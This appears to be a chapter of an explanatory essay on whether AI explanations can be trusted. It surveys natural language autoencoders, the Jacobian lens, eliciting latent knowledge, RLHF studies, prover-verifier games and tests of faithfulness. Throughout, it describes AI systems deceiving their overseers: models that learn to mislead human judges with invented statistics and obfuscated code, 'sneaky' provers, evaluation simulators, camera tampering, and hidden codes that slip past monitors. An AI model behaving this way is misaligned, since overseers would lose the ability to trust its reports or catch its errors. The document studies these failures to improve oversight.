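If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The systems in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text leaves out 20 to 40 per cent of the variation. Some of that could be alien content, but it could also be ordinary detail that doesn't fit into 500 tokens.

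The score doesn't require readable English. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the score rose, much as the Facebook bots' English drifted when they were rewarded only for the deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalising the verbaliser for moving too far from that starting point. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

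The descriptions have helped people find out why a model misbehaved. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model had begun to treat the user as a Russian speaker long before it answered, and sometimes before anything in the question pointed to Russia. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

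They could also change what the model did by editing a description. Claude was about to end a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference to Claude's own activation, Claude ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. A verbaliser described how each model's activations differed from the original model's, and for most of the models the description revealed the word.

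In each of these cases, people could learn about the model without it explaining itself or even cooperating, which is more evidence against step 4 of the shutdown argument.

The verbaliser writes grammatical English but otherwise has little ability to communicate. It has no information about who will read the text, and nobody can ask it to clarify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some verbalisers further to answer questions about an activation, but simple changes of wording shifted their scores by up to ten percentage points. The systems also confidently made up answers, and the researchers found these harder to spot because a question suggests what a plausible answer would look like.

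### When a high score hides a false description

The verbaliser's descriptions often contain false claims. For a text about Korean royal records, its output included a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstruction score improved.

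Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is a weakness of the score itself. A sentence can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, "the man with the martini" may identify someone at a party who is in fact drinking water.

Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that the words mean what a human reader takes them to mean. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "medicine" and "music" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reconstructing. The score would be the same, but a person would read that a conversation about antibiotics was about music.

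Denamganaï also measured how much a reader can learn from the descriptions, using nearly 100 conversations with each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model used either the descriptions or the transcript to pick the true account from alternatives that differed from it by one or two false claims. Its score with mismatched evidence was the baseline, and the result was the share of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score that it closed. It closed 12 per cent of the gap for Qwen and about 25 per cent for Gemma when using the descriptions, compared with between 92 and 100 per cent when using the transcript. If the baseline were 40 out of 100, closing 12 per cent of the gap would raise the score only to about 47.

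The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58 to 74 per cent for Qwen. This fits the training, which rewards a description for matching its own activation but never for ruling out a similar, false account. A private code doesn't explain the failure, because Denamganaï found signs of one in Gemma's autoencoder but not in Qwen's, and both did badly.

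The transcript doesn't help answer questions about the model's own processing. Denamganaï asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, and checked by running the model again without the hint. A simple probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing also got little improvement on a task of this kind, and suggest that the activations may hold little information about what the model would otherwise have done. The probe's success is evidence against that explanation for the models Denamganaï tested, but not necessarily for those Bazzani and Mossing used.

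More training doesn't reliably make the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their measures of usefulness improved early on, but the descriptions later became less informative about the period of a text and methods for solving mathematics problems, while the reconstruction score kept rising. They reduced false claims by having another language model reward true ones and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, so they did it only for a short stage at the end.

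### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text. This method doesn't need a second model to write a description.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in the network's last layer changes when a number in an earlier layer, ℓ, changes slightly. The researchers average this table over many positions in 1,000 texts:

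J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(layer ℓ).

The method multiplies an activation h by J, and the model's output table W converts the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Leaving out a scaling step, the scores are W × J × h. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations 3 and 1. If raising the first by one adds 0.5 to the score for "spider" on average, and raising the second by one subtracts 0.2, then "spider" scores 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.3. Averaging over many texts picks out words the model is generally ready to produce, whether or not it produces them this time.

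The lens can reveal steps the model takes without writing them down. Claude completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. On 50 questions with an unstated step like this, such swaps made Claude Sonnet 4.5 give the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time.

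J-space is the paper's name for the part of the activations that a small number of these word patterns can make up. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, but it largely determines what the model can report. The researchers split their patterns for particular concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part for another concept's moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the far larger outside part.

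The rest of the activity can include ordinary human concepts, such as language and line length, that the model uses without being ready to talk about them. In one test, researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Claude also broke lines of text at about the right width without any number appearing in the lens, though numbers did appear when someone asked how long the lines were.

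The lens outputs a ranked list of words with no grammar, so a person has to work out how they fit together. "Spider" and "eight" are easy to connect, but a list such as "fake", "test" and "careful" could describe several thoughts. The basic method also covers only concepts that the model can express in one token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the method to longer expressions by deriving a pattern from each candidate phrase and comparing it with the activation, though a person or another system still has to supply the candidates.

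A machine concept that has no word can appear in the lens only through the existing words it makes more likely. Coining a word for it would not be enough to change this, because the lens covers only words that a model can write. Gemma could read the words that Hewitt and colleagues taught it but could not write them.

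## Explanations that satisfy people without being true

A natural language autoencoder's training score can rise while its descriptions remain false. Much the same can happen when people do the scoring. If people keep the systems they feel they understand, they select for explanations that satisfy them, which favours true explanations only as far as people can tell them from false ones.

A little algebra shows the difficulty. Let c be the share of a system's answers that are correct, a₁ the share of its correct answers that people approve, and a₀ the share of its wrong answers that they approve. The share of all its answers that people approve is then

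A = c × a₁ + (1 − c) × a₀.

Suppose half the answers are correct, and people approve 80 per cent of the correct ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate, A, is then 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If the system improves until 75 per cent of its answers are correct, A rises to 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. But A also rises to 0.7 if the system doesn't improve and people start approving 60 per cent of its wrong answers (0.4 + 0.3). Training that rewards only approval rewards both changes equally. Operators who switch off whatever they feel they don't understand also select for explanations that satisfy them, whether or not those explanations are true.

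An explanation can also be legible (easy to read and follow) without being faithful, which means reporting what actually produced the system's answer. A bank's letter may clearly give low income as the reason for a refusal when the system was really responding to the applicant's postcode. A full record of the network's arithmetic is faithful but not legible. DeepSeek's language reward favoured legibility but did nothing to improve faithfulness.

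### Explaining and convincing

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, warned that explanations should serve to inform people, "never to appease or convince them". They gave the example of an early system that explained its decisions in English, but with after-the-fact rationalisations that did not always match how it had reached them. They argued that training a system to convince people of an answer it has already settled on rewards deception whenever that answer is wrong.

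People also rationalise. Yampolskiy cites experiments in which split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of the brain, often made up reasons for their actions afterwards. Yampolskiy adds that an advanced AI could fit a false explanation to what a particular listener can follow. A good teacher fits true explanations to listeners in the same way, so greater communicative competence makes a system better at giving both kinds of explanation.

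Critch and Krueger wanted researchers to find out which features of an explanation people instinctively prefer and which ones improve their judgement. Psychologists had found that people like explanations that are simple and that help them make predictions. The preference for simplicity will mislead people when the truth is complicated. Wanting explanations that help with prediction is healthier, but people can be wrong about whether an explanation does this until they have tried it on new cases.

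### Reporting what people would believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described how a machine could give false answers even if nobody rewards it for doing so. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It considers many plans, predicts what the vault's camera would show under each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have information about the tampering.

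Christiano and colleagues wanted to add a "reporter" to the AI that would answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two different reporters would do equally well on those. A direct translator puts the AI's own information into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when people's beliefs are wrong, such as when the tampering is too clever for people to detect, and that is when an honest answer matters most.

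The paper tries several remedies and looks for a way in which each could fail.

- A person could operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then supply the true answers. The reporter might learn to simulate a more careful person, who thinks of every trick that a human could think of but none that only the AI could.
- AI assistants could help people understand more of what the AI has learned. This might be far too expensive. It could cost much more to train a future AlphaFold that explains why each protein folds as it does than one that only predicts the shape.
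- People could adopt the AI's own model of the world. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", which is the problem of alien content again.

The Alignment Research Center, which produced the paper, later offered prizes for further ideas. One idea in its *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possibilities a person would consider. Its answers would vary, but they would still reflect only human beliefs.

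These are worst-case arguments, because Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible way for it to fail. The arguments do not show that real systems usually become human simulators. In 2021 the team was optimistic about making significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear account of why the problem is hard.

A proof from 2026 supports the view that it is hard. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, separate honesty from truthfulness. An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the one that the system itself treats as most probable, so that, for every alternative answer y′,

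P(y | what the system observes) ≥ P(y′ | what the system observes),

where P is the probability according to the system's own model of the world. A weather system with a faulty model can therefore be honest and wrong. Friedl and colleagues call a system that gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator need not be human.

They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator. Suppose a programmer labels 1,000 programs as correct or faulty and mislabels 50 by always overlooking the same kind of bug. A system that gives the true label earns 950 rewards, while one that predicts the programmer's label earns 1,000.

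They also prove that perfect evaluation during training isn't enough if the evaluator would make mistakes later. If the programmer labels all 1,000 programs correctly, both systems earn 1,000 rewards. The systems disagree only on later programs with bugs that the programmer would miss, and no training reward depends on those.

This second result is that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but it does not establish how likely that is. It applies to training that does not distinguish between systems that perform equally well, so it does not rule out methods that look inside systems and favour honest ones. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability for this. They also assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables. Without that assumption, they point out, it is unclear what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart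 in the system's model.

### What training on approval did

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that the second network scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training made models more accurate or only more convincing.

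In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from different models. Then 35 experienced readers, who could consult the passage, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right.

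In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the program and write their own tests. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a scoring network here, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that students checked programs in much the same way. In both tasks, people earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether they were judging a model from before or after the training.

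Approval rose in all three versions, but the models' accuracy barely changed.

| What training rewarded | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Mistaken verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Predicted Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Passing the two simplest program tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

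The figures for accepted wrong answers cover only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. In one version, readers were mistaken 58.5 per cent of the time, worse than tossing a coin. The readers did not become careless either, since they used the full three minutes per question throughout, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests.

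The trained question-answering models supported wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotes and consistent arguments that contained subtle errors. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to see.

Training on a stand-in for approval made the faulty programs harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate parts. Students who couldn't follow a program relied on a few tests of their own, which the program often passed. People approved more of the programs after this training. That is a problem for the shutdown argument, which depends on people rejecting what they cannot follow.

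When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people much less often. The problem was therefore mainly what the training rewarded. However, rewarding correctness is possible only where someone already has the right answers.

The experiment is two years old and used small models with about seven billion parameters. Few people can read 5,000 tokens carefully in the three minutes allowed, and the answer key came from readers with no time limit. More time would presumably have helped participants spot some of the false arguments. But someone overseeing a system that produces hundreds of answers a day may have even less time for each.

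### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check, instead of asking people what they find convincing. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems with known answers (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first trained a model only to reach the right answer. It became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

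The researchers then set up a game between a strong model, the prover, and a verifier initially trained with about a thousandth as much computing. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers added the prover's solutions to the next verifier's training data, so that old tricks would be less likely to work again. Ideally, the verifier would eventually accept all the helpful prover's solutions and reject every wrong one.

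In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round claimed that 5 × 9 = 36, which is easy to spot. One from the third round multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Its arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

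After several rounds, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's. The helpful prover had kept about half the accuracy gained by training only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax."

They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was correct. They continued each round until fewer than 20 per cent of the prover's answers were right, though some verifiers became robust enough to prevent this collapse. Retraining the verifier on its mistakes usually delayed the next collapse, but the researchers could do this only because they had the right answers. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people did not get better at judging the prover's solutions from one round to the next.

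The method also does little to show whether an explanation is faithful. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a legible solution, which lets a reader check an answer, from an account of how the model reached it. A legible solution is usually enough for a mathematics problem, but not for someone whose bank has refused them a loan, because a reasonable argument for the refusal might have nothing to do with how the bank's system reached its decision.

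Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, removed almost all of the tax by dividing the work between two models. The solver is trained only to find the right answer. The translator then writes a solution that ends in the solver's answer and that a verifier can check. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translator 56.9 per cent. A single model trained in roughly Kirchner and colleagues' way was right 22.3 per cent of the time. Kim and Lee note that this model may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution.

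The result supports an objection to step 4 of the shutdown argument: the system that makes a discovery need not be the one that explains it. But Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. By that measure 99.8 per cent were faithful, though the translator could reach the same answer by a different route. It also had to write up the 43 per cent of answers that were wrong. Training penalised it for making those answers convincing, which again required an answer key. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

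### When the explanation is a research report

Research reports are harder to check than school mathematics because few readers can repeat the experiments. Readers who don't know the subject well may therefore miss an overstated conclusion.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original papers' authors firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. These reviewers were unusually well informed because they had already studied the same questions. When an AI system makes a real discovery, there may be no reviewer who has done so.

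According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, as AI systems take on longer tasks with more autonomy, the quality of oversight will determine how far people can trust them.

### Do readers judge new cases better?

The most direct test of an explanation is whether it helps readers judge cases they haven't seen. Suppose an AI system predicts which compounds will kill a bacterium and explains that a certain ring of atoms is responsible. Researchers show three groups of chemists the same past results. One group also gets the explanation about the ring, another gets a fluent explanation with no useful content, and the third gets no explanation. All three then predict the results for 100 other compounds that a laboratory has already tested. In 20 of these, another part of the molecule blocks the ring, so the explanation doesn't hold.

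| Group | Correct on 80 usual compounds | Correct on 20 blocked compounds | Total correct | Satisfaction out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 10 | 66 | Not asked |
| Empty explanation | 55 | 11 | 66 | 6.1 |
| Ring explanation | 76 | 4 | 80 | 5.2 |

In these invented figures, the ring explanation closes (80 − 66) / (100 − 66), or about 41 per cent, of the gap between the chemists' unaided score and a perfect one. The chemists learn nothing from the empty explanation but like it better, so a developer who chose explanations by how much the chemists liked them would keep the empty one.

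The table also shows how the test can mislead. The ring explanation makes the chemists worse on the blocked compounds, because they now apply a rule that fails there. If the new cases had included only usual compounds, nobody would have noticed, just as a wrong Odeen rule can tag nearly every structure correctly. Researchers therefore need to include cases unlike the ones the explanation came from, but they may not know which cases those are.

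They also have to decide what counts as a correct prediction. If the system is right about only 70 of the compounds, someone who predicts its output perfectly will score 70 against the laboratory's results. They should compare predictions with the system's output to test whether an explanation is faithful, and with the laboratory's results to test whether it is true. When nobody can yet measure the truth, only the test of faithfulness is possible.

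### Does changing the stated reason change the answer?

Suppose a bank's system refuses 100 applicants and gives two unpaid loans as the reason each time. Researchers can test that reason by deleting the unpaid loans from each application and running the system again. If 60 refusals became approvals, that would be good evidence for the stated reason if deleting some other item reversed only 10 refusals, but poor evidence if it reversed 55.

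A reason can fail this test and still be genuine. If the applicant also has a very low income, and either problem would be enough for a refusal, deleting the unpaid loans won't change the decision. The system may also infer the deleted information from other entries, such as a high interest rate on a later loan. The edited application may also be unlike any real one, in which case the system's response to it is weak evidence of how it treats ordinary applicants.

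An explanation that passes the test may still apply only to one decision. Critch and Krueger describe methods that find the few inputs whose small changes would most affect a particular decision, but those inputs may not be the ones that matter for an applicant with quite different finances. A faithful explanation can also reveal a bad reason. If changing the postcode reverses the decision, the bank has learned that its system uses postcodes, but not whether postcodes reliably predict who will repay.

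### Do independent checks agree?

People can have another person or a program check an explanation. A proof assistant can check a formal proof, and other AI systems can help people check explanations in ordinary language. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's criticisms of the summaries.

Agreement between checkers means little if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss one false explanation in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred, but if they have the same blind spots, both could miss one in ten. Kirchner and colleagues found that a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over successive rounds. They suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. In the diamond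 example, Christiano and colleagues similarly worry that more cameras would make tampering harder, but a sufficiently capable AI might still fool all of them.

A check may also confirm the result without confirming the explanation. Finding that a compound kills the bacterium does not show that the ring of atoms is responsible. To show that, a laboratory would also have to test a similar compound without the ring.

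### Does the system admit that it has no explanation?

Critch and Krueger propose that AI systems should report their confidence, and that it should match how often they are right. For example, about 90 per cent of the statements that a system gives a probability of about 90 per cent should be true. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have tested whether AI agents communicate uncertainty about experimental results. The newsletter Import AI quotes their view that a confident wrong number is worse than honest uncertainty, because people who later rely on the number can't tell that it is wrong.

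Accurate confidence reports can still be useless. If 80 of a system's 100 explanations are true and it gives each one an 80 per cent probability of being true, its confidence matches its record, but nobody learns which 20 to distrust. A system that always declines to explain would mislead nobody, but it would be useless too. Researchers therefore have to count both how many sound explanations a system gives and how often it reports having none. They also need test cases where they know that no sound explanation was available to it.

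Training on approval works against such admissions. Suppose a system earns 1 when people accept its explanation and 0 when it admits that it has none, and loses k when they reject a false explanation. If people accept a share q of false explanations, a false one earns q − (1 − q)k on average. Admitting ignorance pays better only if

k > q / (1 − q).

In Wen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena version, people accepted 46.7 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 70.2 per cent afterwards. With those values for q, the penalty would have to exceed about 0.88 before training and 2.36 afterwards. As a system becomes more persuasive, its developers must therefore increase the penalty for the false explanations that people catch.

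All four tests become less reliable if developers train systems to pass them. Critch and Krueger make this point about formal safety tests, which developers may learn to satisfy without making a system safer. For very high-stakes uses, they recommend keeping some criteria out of the design process and using them only for the final decision to deploy. The same precaution would suit tests of explanations, which could use new cases, altered reasons and outside checkers that the developers have not encountered.
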